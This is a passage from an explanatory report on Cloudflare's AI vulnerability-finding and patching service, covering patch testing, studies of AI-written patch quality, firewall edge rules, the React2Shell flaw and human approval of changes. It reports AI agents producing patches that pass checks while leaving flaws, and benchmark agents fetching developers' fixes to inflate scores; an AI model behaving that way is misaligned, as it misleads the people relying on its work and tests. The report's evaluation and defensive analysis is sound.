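Checking whether a project uses a library's vulnerable functions can remove many irrelevant alerts. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, examined 113 alerts that scanners had produced by matching library versions in 16 open-source projects to lists of known flaws. Only 9 of the alerts were real. The check cut the list to 42 alerts, including all 9 real ones and 33 false alarms. An automated version cut the alerts in 12 projects written in Go by 74 percent, from 121 to 31. These alerts concerned known flaws in libraries, so a list of new flaws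 in private code may not shrink as much.

Some of the remaining false alarms come from code that the application can call but an attacker can't exploit. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tested reachability tools on 30 Go cases, notes that a vulnerable function may appear in the map of calls even though the conditions needed to trigger the flaw never occur.

Reachability tools can also mislabel code that runs as unreachable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, ran two Python programs and recorded which functions executed. In one program, static analysis had labelled 123 functions unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In the other, 19 of 24 did. All five security findings that the analysis had marked unreachable were in code that ran. The researchers chose programs for which two maps of the function calls disagreed, so these error rates are probably higher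 than usual. But a few missing calls can make many functions look unreachable. Adding four calls to a map made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

These results support raising a rating when there is evidence of exposure, but not lowering it for lack of such evidence. A request that reaches a piece of code proves the code is live, but a lack of requests may only mean that nobody has tried yet. Cloudflare has not published a comparison between rankings that use traffic data and rankings by severity alone, so it is unclear how much the traffic data helps. A customer that knows which of its past flaws attackers exploited could make this comparison by ranking all its past flaws both ways, using only data from before the attacks.

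## Writing and testing the code patch

Cloudflare's internal system takes about five minutes to turn a checked finding into a tested patch. Its main safeguard is a test that must fail on the old code and pass on the new code, but a wrong patch can still pass. In two independent studies, 20 to 40 percent of AI-written patches that passed automated checks were wrong.

### How the internal system makes a patch

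Each hunter attaches a draft patch and a test to its finding. After triage, a separate agent called the Fixer, which runs on a different model from the hunters, takes over. Cloudflare describes these steps:

1. The Fixer rewrites the patch and the test to match the repository's style.
2. It runs the test on the unpatched code. The test must fail, which shows that it can detect the flaw.
3. It applies the patch and runs the test again. This time the test must pass.
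4. If the test still fails, or a wider run shows that the patch broke something else, the system blocks the commit (the saved change to the code) and alerts a person.
5. Otherwise the patch stays on a separate branch, which is a working copy of the code, until a person reviews it. The Fixer can't merge it into the main version.

*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test* (2026) calls a test that fails because of a bug and passes once the bug is fixed a "bug reproduction test". The paper found that an agent writing the fix and the test together produced such tests for at least as many bugs as an agent that wrote only tests, and its fixes were no worse. But one misunderstanding can affect both the fix and the test. If a hunter identifies only one of the routes a flaw affects, it will probably patch and test only that route. The Fixer's model may catch the mistake, but Cloudflare describes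 the model's job as adapting and running the hunter's work, not investigating the flaw again.

The Fixer normally runs only the test for the flaw, but it runs the project's full test suite when it can't run that test separately. A team copying this design should run the full suite on every patch, because a test for one flaw reveals almost nothing about the rest of the application.

The 80 findings from a typical repository take nearly seven hours at five minutes each, about half of the 14 hours Cloudflare gives for the whole process from scan to proposed patches. Cloudflare calls the Fixer the youngest and slowest part of the system.

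### What Cloudflare has confirmed for customers

In Cloudflare's service for customers, each patch must also pass automated checks and a review by Cloudflare's staff. Sanderson and colleagues explain how they test edge rules but not how they test code patches. The service builds on the internal system, so it may also use the fail-then-pass test, but Cloudflare has not confirmed this.

Running such a test on a customer's application could be difficult. Cloudflare would have to build and start the application, which may need a database, passwords and connections to other services. Cloudflare's engineers have these for their own code, but a customer may have given Cloudflare only permission to read the repository. The launch post says that customers review each result before deciding whether to test or deploy it, so they may have to do some of the testing themselves.

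Cloudflare has not said which Daybreak model writes the patches. Customers should ask which one does, and should also ask for each patch's test and the output from running that test before and after the patch is applied.

### A patch that passes its test and leaves the flaw

Consider again the online shop where shoppers can read other people's orders by changing the order number. The shop has one route that displays an order, GET /orders/1002, and another that exports it as a spreadsheet, GET /orders/1002/export. An agent finds the flaw in the first route and adds an ownership check:

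```python
def show_order(order_id, user):
    order = find_order(order_id)
    if order.customer_id != user.id:   # added by the patch
        raise NotFound()
    return page(order)

def export_order(order_id, user):
    order = find_order(order_id)       # no ownership check
    return spreadsheet(order)
```

The test logs in as Alice, requests Bob's order and passes only if the shop returns "not found". It fails on the old code, which returns Bob's order, and passes on the new code. However, Alice can still download Bob's order through the export route. The patch passed because nobody tested that route, and the team may now close the finding.

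A better patch would put the check in a shared function that both routes use to load an order. That would also protect the export route, but if customer support staff use the same function to look up shoppers' orders, they would get "not found" too. Alice's test would still pass because it doesn't check staff access.

A patch can also create a new flaw. Suppose the agent adds a line that logs every refused request in full, including the cookie that keeps the shopper logged in. Anyone who can read the logs could then use that cookie to take over the shopper's account, even though both order routes are now safe.

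Each failure needs a different check. Testers can attack related routes to see whether the original flaw remains, and try what legitimate users do to see whether the patch has broken something else. Finding a new flaw usually requires someone to read the changed code or scan it again, because no existing test was written to look for it.

In May, Cloudflare reported that when it let a model write its own patches, a few went out that fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else the code depended on. It has not published how many patches did this, the total number of patches, or what they broke. Cloudflare also warned that teams that skip regression tests, which check that existing features still work, tend to release worse bugs than the ones they wanted to fix.

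### How often passing patches are wrong

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. Most were flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. DARPA announced that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. The systems also found some flaws that nobody had planted. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* describes at least two security flaws that its system found in the database software SQLite, whose developers fixed them on 5 August.

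The competition used models that are now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The winning team, Team Atlanta, later tested newer models on 63 crashes from the final. Its *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports the results for ten combinations of coding agent and model, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent received the code, an input that crashed the program and the crash log, and had up to three attempts at a patch. The patch had to compile, pass the project's existing tests and stop the crash. These checks are at least as strict as those in Cloudflare's usual run, since they include the whole test suite.

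The researchers then reviewed the patches by hand. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes, and about 20 percent of the patches that passed its automated checks were wrong. The weakest fixed about 36, and about 40 percent of its passing patches were wrong. In an earlier study of the same 63 crashes, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fixed 33. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

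They found 145 wrong patches in all, some of which had more than one problem.

| Problem | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour changes or breaks | 55 | A new check ends a function early, so the rest of its work never happens |
| The patch hides the symptom | 38 | The patch enlarges a block of memory but leaves the miscalculation that overflowed it |
| The new check is too weak | 28 | A size limit still lets the program reserve huge amounts of memory |
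| The patch trusts the wrong data | 15 | The program still relies on a length that the attacker supplies |
| The protection is the wrong kind | 15 | The patch limits a dangerous feature to certain protocols when it should disable it |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The patch is reasonable but imperfect |

Researchers at Northwestern University found a similar gap, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). They collected 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects, along with the tests that the projects' developers had added when they fixed each bug. The newest model they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash for about 90 percent of the bugs but passed the developers' tests for only about 61 percent. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash therefore failed those tests.

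One patch for PHP, a programming language widely used for websites, stopped a crash by rejecting any unusual input, including input that PHP is supposed to accept. PHP's existing tests didn't detect the problem, but the test that the maintainers had written for the real fix did.

If a typical Cloudflare repository had a similar error rate of 20 percent, and all 80 patches passed their automated checks, 16 of them would be wrong. The true number could be lower, because Cloudflare's hunters supply more information than a crash log and newer models may write better patches. It could also be higher, because both studies mainly tested crashes, which are easy to recognise. A typical web application has more flaws like the missing ownership check, which a test can detect only if its author knows who should have access to what.

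### Results for newer models

The highest published score for a recent model is hard to interpret. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 percent of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a test based on publicly known flaws in C and C++ programs. The paper cautions that Sol may have remembered the developers' fixes from its training, and that SEC-bench checks each patch against only one proof of concept. A patch can therefore pass by blocking that one input without fixing the flaw.

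Agents can also find the answers during a test. In the Northwestern study, one agent with web access fetched the developers' own fix within its first four actions. Another copied an earlier fix from the project's history almost line for line. Looking through the history is sensible when repairing real software, but it inflates a benchmark score. By contrast, telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points, and a customer can easily give Cloudflare those instructions.

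Once a patch stops the crash, the AutoPatchBench test (Meta, 2025) checks the program further by fuzzing it, which means running it on many other generated inputs, and by comparing its behaviour with that of a correctly repaired version. A security team patching a new flaw has no correct version to compare with, but it can still use fuzzing and check that legitimate requests get the same answers before and after the patch.

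None of the four skill tests that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6-Cyber measured patching, so the model's results at finding and exploiting flaws don't show how often its patches are correct.

Human reviewers disagree too, which makes correctness harder to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes and either accept each one or request revisions. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. But they also accepted only 68 percent of 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The AI-written changes fixed general bugs and were produced by agents from 2024 and 2025, so the study is weaker evidence about current security patches than the other two.

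### The dispute over 1Password's study

The password manager company 1Password reported a much worse figure. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with special access for security work, on six recent, complex vulnerabilities. Each model tried to patch each vulnerability 540 times. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the real fix, leaving 6,080.

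According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0 percent of the LLMs' patches fixed the vulnerability without causing other problems. Another 20.1 percent fixed it but wrongly changed how the application behaved. The remaining 53.9 percent left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both. These averages include prompts in which the researchers deliberately gave the LLMs wrong information.

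The grading was unreliable. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points out that the two models graded the patches, including their own, and that their grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9 percent of the time. The reference answer for a Linux flaw contained a mistake that the kernel's maintainers had made in their first fix and soon corrected. Of 783 AI-written patches for that flaw, 248 repeated the mistake, and the graders caught it in only 24. The study also had no comparison group of human developers.

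In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits published a rebuttal in September. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI to fix open-source software, so it has an interest in the outcome. Hussain, who used to work there, separately criticises the study for arithmetic errors and overlooking earlier research such as AutoPatchBench.

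The 26 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how Cloudflare's patches will perform. Some of the study's other findings are more useful. The models often fixed the path used in the proof of concept but missed a parallel path to the same flaw, as in the export example. They also produced good patches more often when they had correct guidance (31 percent) than when the guidance was wrong (15 percent). The same graders produced both figures, so the exact values are doubtful, but the difference is plausible. In Cloudflare's system, a hunter that misidentifies the cause of a flaw could mislead whoever repairs it.

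### What happened to patches in real projects

OpenAI and Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, which uses OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them, and also work with the projects on patches and tests. The program's results therefore reflect the combined work of the engineers and the models.

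In the first week, the engineers submitted 64 proposed changes to 19 projects, which accepted 37, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some of these added tests or security tools and did not fix a flaw. By 5 November, the project's running total in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covered 72 codebases:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Issues reported | 2,055 |
| Issues still waiting for a patch | 1,376 |
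| Patches written | 679 |
| Patches accepted | 472 |
| Patches still open | 207 |

Maintainers had accepted about 70 percent of the patches by then. The accepted and open patches add up to 679, so the total excludes rejected patches. At least one patch was rejected. flyingpenguin writes that the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own. The maintainers' version contained a flaw that let a visitor crash the server. Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer who said the patches worked and needed only minor changes, but Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish.

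Two thirds of the reported issues still had no patch, which suggests that finding flaws is now faster than repairing them, even with expert help. The total doesn't show how many accepted patches later turned out to be wrong.

Google has published even less about failures. When Google DeepMind introduced its patching agent, CodeMender, in October 2025, it said the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. Researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, but Google did not say how many patches they or the projects rejected.

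Google's Chrome team uses a similar approach on a larger scale. One agent proposes several patches, another chooses among them, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. According to AppSec Santa (2026), Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. AppSec Santa also notes that Google published no figures for fixes that broke something or had to be withdrawn.

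Team Atlanta's results support asking for several patches. When an agent chose among patches that came from different models and had all passed the automated checks, its choices were at least as good as the best single model's patches. Three patches per flaw worked about as well as larger numbers and cost less. A team could use this method for its most serious flaws, where the extra cost is easiest to justify.

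### What to check in a patch

Marcelo Oliveira of GitHub, which offers its own AI patching tool, says that every proposed fix should explain the risk and include evidence that it removes the weakness without breaking expected behaviour, in Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026). A reviewer can test that evidence in this order:

1. Write down the rule that the code should enforce before reading the patch. For the online shop, it might be "Shoppers may read only their own orders, and support staff may read any order."
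2. Run the test on the version of the code that is in production. It should fail because Alice receives Bob's order, not because the test database is missing or a password has expired.
3. Apply the patch and run the same test again. Make sure that the patch hasn't weakened the test, switched off another test or changed the test settings.
4. Look for other ways to break the rule. Search for every place that loads an order, including exports, older versions of the API and background jobs, and try the attack there. Vary the original attack as well, in case the patch blocks only one input.
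5. Run the full test suite and try the main legitimate uses. Alice should still be able to read and export her own orders, and support staff should still be able to help her.
6. Read every changed line and ask why the fix needs it. Pay particular attention to new logging, error messages, outside libraries and exceptions to security checks.
7. Scan the patched code again, preferably with a different model, and keep the new tests so that a later change can't quietly bring the flaw back.

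If the patch fails at step 2, the reviewer should recheck the finding before working on the code, because the flaw may not exist in production or the test may not detect it. A failure at step 4 usually calls for a fix in shared code, which then needs all the later checks because it affects more of the application.

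## Blocking attacks at the network edge before the patch ships

Even urgent fixes for Cloudflare's own code can take days to reach production, but a new security rule reaches 90 percent of the company's servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Such a rule can therefore block the requests that trigger a flaw while engineers test the patch, although the flaw stays in the code.

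### Which flaws a rule can cover

A rule works only if the attack differs from legitimate requests in something the firewall can inspect, such as the method, the path, a header (a labelled line of extra information) or the body. SQL injection often meets this condition because customers rarely type database commands into a shop's search box.

Cloudflare can't block attacks on the missing ownership check from the previous section this way. When Alice requests GET /orders/1002 to read Bob's order, her request has the same form as Bob's own. To tell them apart, Cloudflare would need to know who owns order 1002, which is recorded in the shop's database. A simple rule could only block the whole route, which would lock Bob out too. Cloudflare also sells API Shield, which blocks any request that doesn't match a description of valid ones, but Alice's request would normally match and get through.

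A rule also can't block traffic that doesn't pass through Cloudflare. If the shop's server accepts direct connections from the internet, an attacker who learns the server's address can bypass the rule. The customer should block those connections before relying on the rule.

Cloudflare limits each rule to the method, path and other request details needed to reach the vulnerable code. Sanderson and colleagues write that the service suggests no rule if a route's pattern contains only variables and wildcards. A pattern such as /:page matches almost any page on a site, so it can't narrow a rule. An application that handles all requests through one such pattern would get code patches but probably no edge rules.

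### How a method override gets past an access check

Cloudflare's example, the HTTP method override bypass, is a good candidate for a rule because the attack needs an unusual instruction in the request. Ordinary web forms can send only GET and POST requests, so some applications let a form send POST with an instruction to treat it as another method, such as DELETE. The *method-override* documentation for Express, a popular web framework, describes a module that does this. By default, the module replaces the request's method with the value in a header called X-HTTP-Method-Override, if there is one. Developers can choose a different header or put the instruction in the web address.

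The danger comes from the order in which the application does things. Suppose that any shopper may use POST /orders to submit an order, while only staff may use DELETE /orders to clear out cancelled ones:

1. A shopper sends POST /orders with an override header that contains DELETE.
2. The access check reads the method, finds POST and lets the request through.
3. The override module changes the method to DELETE.
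4. The shop deletes the orders.

Express warns developers to run the module before any code that depends on the request method. That corrects the order inside the application, but a proxy or firewall in front of it still reads the original method before the module changes it.

Real products have had this flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-37236* (2026) describes it in grpc-gateway, which translates web requests for programs that use another protocol. Version 2.28.0 accepted any method named in the header, so an attacker could get past method-based checks in a proxy or WAF. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, and the entry appeared on 28 August 2026, six days before Cloudflare launched its service. In May, GCVE's *GHSA-vxrr-w42w-w76g* (2026) reported a similar flaw in Flight, a PHP framework, where an override could skip login checks and rate limits that ran only on POST or DELETE requests. Flight's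 developers added a setting that turns overrides off.

### An illustrative rule

For the shop, a rule based on Cloudflare's documentation might look like this, with the action set to Block:

```
http.host eq "shop.example.com"
and http.request.method eq "POST"
and http.request.uri.path eq "/orders"
and any(lower(http.request.headers["x-http-method-override"][*])[*] eq "delete")
```

A request must meet all four conditions before Cloudflare blocks it:

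- **Host.** The first line limits the rule to the shop, so it can't affect the company's other sites.
- **Method.** The second line matches the method that the visitor actually sent. Cloudflare's *Standard fields* specifies capital letters here. The Express module accepts overrides only on POST requests unless a developer changes the setting.
- **Path.** The third line limits the rule to the route that leads to the vulnerable code.
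- **Override header.** Cloudflare converts header names to lower case but leaves their values as the visitor typed them, according to Cloudflare's *http.request.headers*. The `lower()` function therefore makes the rule match "DELETE" and "Delete" as well. A visitor can also send the same header several times. The `[*]` notation applies the comparison to every copy, and `any()` requires just one of them to match.

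Ordinary orders and ordinary DELETE requests from staff pass because neither has an override header. The shop's own access check still applies to both.

The rule has gaps, most of which depend on how the shop's code works. If the shop also accepts the override in the web address, an attacker can put it there instead. If the shop treats /orders/ as the same route as /orders, the rule's path condition misses requests to /orders/. When a request has too many headers, Cloudflare's list of them can also be incomplete, and the field `http.request.headers.truncated` is then true. A more cautious rule would also block those requests on this route.

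The source code shows which forms of the instruction the application accepts, so the rule's author can cover those forms without affecting other requests. A reviewer should compare the rule with the code line by line.

The rule could also block legitimate users. Suppose the shop's warehouse staff use an old stock program that can't send DELETE, so it sends POST with the override header. The firewall doesn't identify the program's users as staff, so the rule would block their requests along with the attacker's.

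### What synthetic tests can miss

Before a customer sees a proposed edge rule, Cloudflare checks the rule's syntax and tests it on synthetic requests that represent expected traffic. If a check fails or the result is ambiguous, the company holds the rule back and investigates. Sanderson and colleagues say the tests don't use customer traffic, which protects visitors' data and avoids disrupting the site.

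Somebody has to think of the expected requests, so no test will include the old stock program if nobody at Cloudflare has heard of it.

It is also unclear whether the tests include the attack itself. A rule with a misspelled header name would have valid syntax and let every legitimate request through, but it would also let the attack through. The customer should ask for test results showing that the rule blocks the proof of concept and still allows legitimate requests.

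A rule that makes no mistakes on a few hundred test requests can still block many legitimate requests on a busy route. If Cloudflare tested a rule on 200 legitimate requests, randomly sampled from real traffic, and it blocked none, the test couldn't rule out a false-block rate of about 1.5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A rule with that rate would still block none of the 200 about 5 percent of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). On a route with a million legitimate requests a day, it would block 15,000 of them. Lowering the upper limit to 100 a day would take about 30,000 test requests without an error.

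Synthetic requests aren't a random sample of real traffic, so even the 1.5 percent limit isn't guaranteed. A program that sends 5 percent of that traffic could be missing from all 200 tests.

A narrow rule will usually do much better than this. The shop's rule can block only requests with an override header, and there may be very few of those, though the shop would have to check real traffic to know how many.

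### What a log-only trial adds

Cloudflare's firewall can run a rule without enforcing it by using the Log action, which records every matching request and lets it through. Cloudflare's *Actions* recommends this for validating a rule before choosing a more severe action. Only Enterprise customers can use Log, but everyone invited to the new service is an Enterprise customer.

On a route with a million requests a day, one day in Log mode covers 5,000 times as many requests as the 200 tests. Suppose the log shows 60 matches, 58 from the warehouse and 2 from an unknown address. The team can then update the stock program or exempt the warehouse's network address before switching the rule to Block. It should also find out who sent the 2 requests from the unknown address.

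The flaw remains open to attack during the trial. A day's log may miss a job that runs once a month, and it omits attacks that the rule fails to match, because Cloudflare records only the matches.

Cloudflare makes this trade-off in the managed rules it writes for all its customers. In its *WAF Release* (2026), routine new detections move from Log to Block, while urgent ones start at Block. The same approach would suit a customer's own edge rules. If there is no sign of an attack, a day in Log mode adds little risk and can show whether a rule would block legitimate users. If attackers are already probing a critical flaw, it makes more sense to block at once and watch the matches closely for legitimate users.

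### React2Shell and the attempts to evade its rules

The best-documented test of Cloudflare's approach came in December 2025. React is a widely used toolkit for building web pages, and one of its features, React Server Components, runs code on the website's server. In late November, Lachlan Davidson and a research partner, Sylvie, found that this feature didn't properly check some of the data it received, so an attacker could run code on the server with a single request and no login. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182 or "React2Shell", received the maximum severity score of 10.0. It also affected Next.js, a popular framework built on React.

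Davidson reported the flaw to Meta, and the companies involved warned the big hosting and firewall providers before the public announcement. Cloudflare (2025) began blocking the attack for customers on free and paid plans at 17:00 GMT on 2 December. According to Sylvie's account on sylvie.fyi, the announcement was due about 22 hours later, at 7 a.m. Pacific time on 3 December. Cloudflare saw no attempts to exploit the flaw in that time.

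The rule's description didn't name the flaw until the announcement. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) of 3 December added the CVE number and left the detection unchanged. Withholding the name was sensible, because attackers can learn where to look from a firewall rule. Sylvie suspects that rules published by Amazon helped other researchers build a working exploit sooner. A customer with an edge rule for an undisclosed flaw should keep the rule's text as confidential as the finding.

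Attackers began scanning for vulnerable sites within hours of the announcement. The two discoverers were also testing companies that pay for reports of flaws, and found that Cloudflare blocked their exploit. They spent about ten hours trying unsuccessfully to rewrite it to avoid the block. Then Sylvie tried a more general way past firewalls, which worked the same day, and they sent Cloudflare the details that night. A working exploit from other researchers became public about 30 hours after disclosure, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Cloudflare released an improved detection on 10 December.

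Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that the two main rules matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, with a peak of 12.7 million in one hour. Several of the most common tools in the data identified themselves as security companies' scanners, so the total is not a count of criminal attacks. It also leaves out any attack that got past the rules, so it can't be used to judge how well they worked.

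Vercel, which develops Next.js, collected better evidence about its own firewall by offering $50,000 for each new way to bypass it. *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* reports that 116 researchers took part and that Vercel paid $1 million for 20 distinct techniques. Vercel's engineers updated the firewall 20 times in 48 hours.

Vercel also added a second defence inside the applications it hosts, which blocks the step the exploit depends on and alerts staff. The alerts show what has got past the firewall, and from them Vercel concluded that the firewall had been highly effective. The second defence may not have been there from the start, because Sylvie got past the firewall on a Vercel-hosted site the day after disclosure and found no other defence behind it.

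The React2Shell episode supports using edge rules to gain time, since sites had protection before most of their owners had heard of the flaw. A good rule can take a lot of work, though. Experts attacked the React2Shell rules for days, and the providers repaired them each time an attack succeeded. A rule for a private flaw in one online shop won't get that scrutiny, but far fewer attackers will know the flaw exists.

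Edge rules can also help when a patch is incomplete. React's developers soon fixed a related flaw that let an attacker freeze a server, and Cloudflare's rule for the original flaw also covered what their fix had missed. In May 2026, existing rules covered a new React flaw of the same kind, according to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026). The company was still investigating whether a rule could help with other flaws announced at that time.

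### The outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's effort to improve its React2Shell protection led to a serious outage. The WAF inspected at most 128 KB of a request's body, while Next.js accepts 1 MB by default. On 5 December, Cloudflare started raising its limit to match. Cloudflare (2025) explained in its report on the outage what happened next:

1. During the gradual rollout of the new limit, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle it.
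2. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off. They did this through a global configuration system that changes every server within seconds.
3. On FL1, the older version of Cloudflare's proxy software, this made the firewall skip the test rules, as the engineers intended. But the software then tried to read the results of those rules, which didn't exist, and failed.
4. Visitors to the affected sites received an error instead of the page.

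The outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. It affected customers whose sites ran on FL1 and used the Cloudflare Managed Ruleset, the company's standard set of firewall rules for paying customers. They accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. The faulty code had been there for years, but Cloudflare had never used its off switch on that type of rule. The replacement proxy, FL2, didn't have the error.

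The larger limit led to a surge in false positives on real traffic, and Cloudflare reversed the increase for paid plans, according to its *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025). Enterprise customers went back to 128 KB but could ask for 1 MB. A customer whose edge rule has to read request bodies should check which limit applies to its site.

On 18 November, another configuration change had spread instantly and disrupted Cloudflare's network for over two hours. The company had promised changes to prevent this kind of failure. It believed they would have helped on 5 December, but it hadn't finished them.

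It completed them in spring 2026, slightly later than its end-of-March target. Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. If new configuration data is unreadable, its systems use the last working version where they can. These measures directly address the cause of the December outage. They cover Cloudflare's own changes, but a customer's new rule may still take effect everywhere within seconds. A mistake in that rule would normally affect only the customer's own site.

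Cloudflare has decided, for each kind of failure, whether to let traffic through or stop it when no working version is available. Letting traffic through is better for most websites, but it would expose a site that depends on an edge rule to block attacks on a critical flaw. Bypassing Cloudflare during an outage has the same effect. After the November outage, Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber wrote on LinkedIn that companies should ask which protections they had switched off or bypassed, and for how long (Krebs on Security, 2025).

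### Does blocking matter more than fast patching?

Cloudflare argues that the defences around a flaw matter more than the speed of the patch. In May 2026, its engineers wrote that several security teams had set a target of two hours from the publication of a CVE to a patch in production. If regression testing takes a day, a team can meet that target only by skipping the tests. Cloudflare wants companies to make flaws harder to exploit instead, so that the delay before a patch does less damage. That includes blocking attacks before they reach the application and designing the application so that a flaw in one part doesn't give access to the rest.

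The argument about testing is persuasive, especially because AI-written patches often pass automated checks and are still wrong. But Cloudflare sells the defences it recommends, and a firewall rule also has to go live before attackers strike. Cloudflare has usually aimed to deploy a rule within 12 hours of a new proof of concept appearing, which it now considers too slow. The second half of the advice, limiting what an attacker can reach, is therefore at least as important as the firewall.

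The main objection is that customers can use a temporary rule as an excuse not to patch. Once a dashboard shows that Cloudflare is blocking an attack, other work looks more urgent. The service's ranking could add to the delay, because existing protection is one of the factors it considers, and a new edge rule could move the flaw down the list. Cloudflare has not published how long customers take to patch a flaw after a rule goes live, so nobody outside the company can tell how common the problem is.

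The companies that issued the React2Shell rules saw the risk. Cloudflare told customers to update React immediately even though it had issued a rule, and Vercel wrote that "platform protections only buy time". React (2025) told developers not to depend on hosting providers' temporary measures, and repeated the warning when it announced two more flaws on 11 December.

Edge rules also tend to become less reliable with age. If a developer moves the shop's order page from /orders to /v2/orders, the example rule stops matching, and nothing in the code shows that the rule depended on the old path. Each rule should therefore have an owner, a link to the unfinished patch and a review date. An automatic expiry date would be riskier, because it could expose the flaw again before the patch is ready.

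The rule can also make a faulty patch appear to work. If testers send the proof of concept through Cloudflare, the firewall will block it whether or not the patch works. They should run it against a copy of the application that isn't behind the rule. They should remove the rule only after the attack fails on that copy and the same version of the code is live.

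## Approving and rolling out changes

Cloudflare's internal system takes about 14 hours to scan a typical repository and write patches for the flaws it finds. The patches then take 5 to 20 days to reach production, because people have to review them and release them without breaking anything. In the service Cloudflare provides to customers, the customer makes the final decision, but Cloudflare's statements don't make it entirely clear how this works for edge rules.

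### Who decides what

Each proposal must pass automatic checks and then a review by Cloudflare's staff before it reaches the customer. The customer's own staff are the most likely to notice that a rule would block a legitimate program, such as the old stock program in the online shop's warehouse. They therefore need to examine each proposal themselves, even though others have already checked it.

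For code patches, the arrangement is clear: Cloudflare prepares the patch and the customer decides whether to use it. Cloudflare's statements about edge rules are harder to reconcile:

- In the press release, Cloudflare promises that no code fix or edge rule takes effect "without explicit human approval".
- It also writes there that customers "can instruct Cloudflare to deploy" custom rules.
- In the launch post, Sanderson and colleagues write that customers review every result before deciding whether to deploy a change.
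- They also write that if a customer has authorised the service to defend its zone (a domain and its settings on Cloudflare), "we will deploy the rules".

These statements are consistent if the customer approves each rule and Cloudflare then installs it. They could also mean that the customer gives explicit approval once, before seeing the rules, and Cloudflare then deploys them without asking again. The press release also doesn't specify who must give approval, so a decision by Cloudflare's own analysts might be enough.

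The sentence about zones suggests standing permission, because the authorisation covers a whole domain rather than a particular rule. But the promise that customers review every result suggests that each change needs its own approval.

### Approving each rule or giving standing permission

Standing permission saves time when attackers are already active. If they start probing a critical flaw overnight, Cloudflare can block them without contacting the customer first. Cloudflare's managed rules already work much like this. Cloudflare protected its customers against React2Shell before the public announcement, which would have been difficult if it had needed to explain the secret flaw to each of them first.

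A managed rule runs on many sites, so mistakes show up quickly. A custom rule covers one application, and Cloudflare tests it only on synthetic requests. If the rule blocks a program that a warehouse uses to track stock, the customer may not find out until orders stop shipping. Requiring approval for each rule gives someone who knows about the program a chance to object. Waiting for approval is also reasonable for most flaws in private code, since attackers may not have found them yet.

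A customer can use more than one method. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several compromises in software for AI agents. Some systems ask a person to approve a whole plan instead of every step. OpenAI's Codex can run commands inside a sandbox without asking and request approval only for commands that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

For edge rules, a similar boundary could lie between the Log and Block actions. The customer would let Cloudflare deploy any rule in Log mode, which can't block anyone, and would approve each switch to Block. Cloudflare could block without waiting for approval only if the flaw was critical and the logs showed matching attacks. Cloudflare has not said whether it offers such terms.

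*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, suggests showing people whether they can undo an action and asking for extra confirmation if they can't. A customer can switch off a bad edge rule within seconds, but that won't recover the orders the rule blocked.

### From scan to production

Cloudflare's June figures describe one pass over a typical repository of its own, with about 30,000 lines of code.

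| Stage | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 to 4 hours | About 100 findings |
| Triage | Up to 3 hours | 80 distinct flaws |
| Patching, at 5 minutes per flaw | 6 hours 40 minutes | 80 proposed patches |
| Review and release of urgent fixes | 5 days | About 10 flaws fixed in production |
| Review and release of the rest | 15 to 20 days | About 70 flaws fixed in production |

The first three stages take between 12 hours 40 minutes and 13 hours 40 minutes in total, which Cloudflare gives as approximately 14 hours. That is about a tenth of the time an urgent fix takes to reach production, and 3 to 4 percent of the time for other fixes. If Cloudflare scanned and patched twice as fast, it would save 7 hours, so an urgent fix would arrive about 5 percent sooner and other fixes less than 2 percent sooner.

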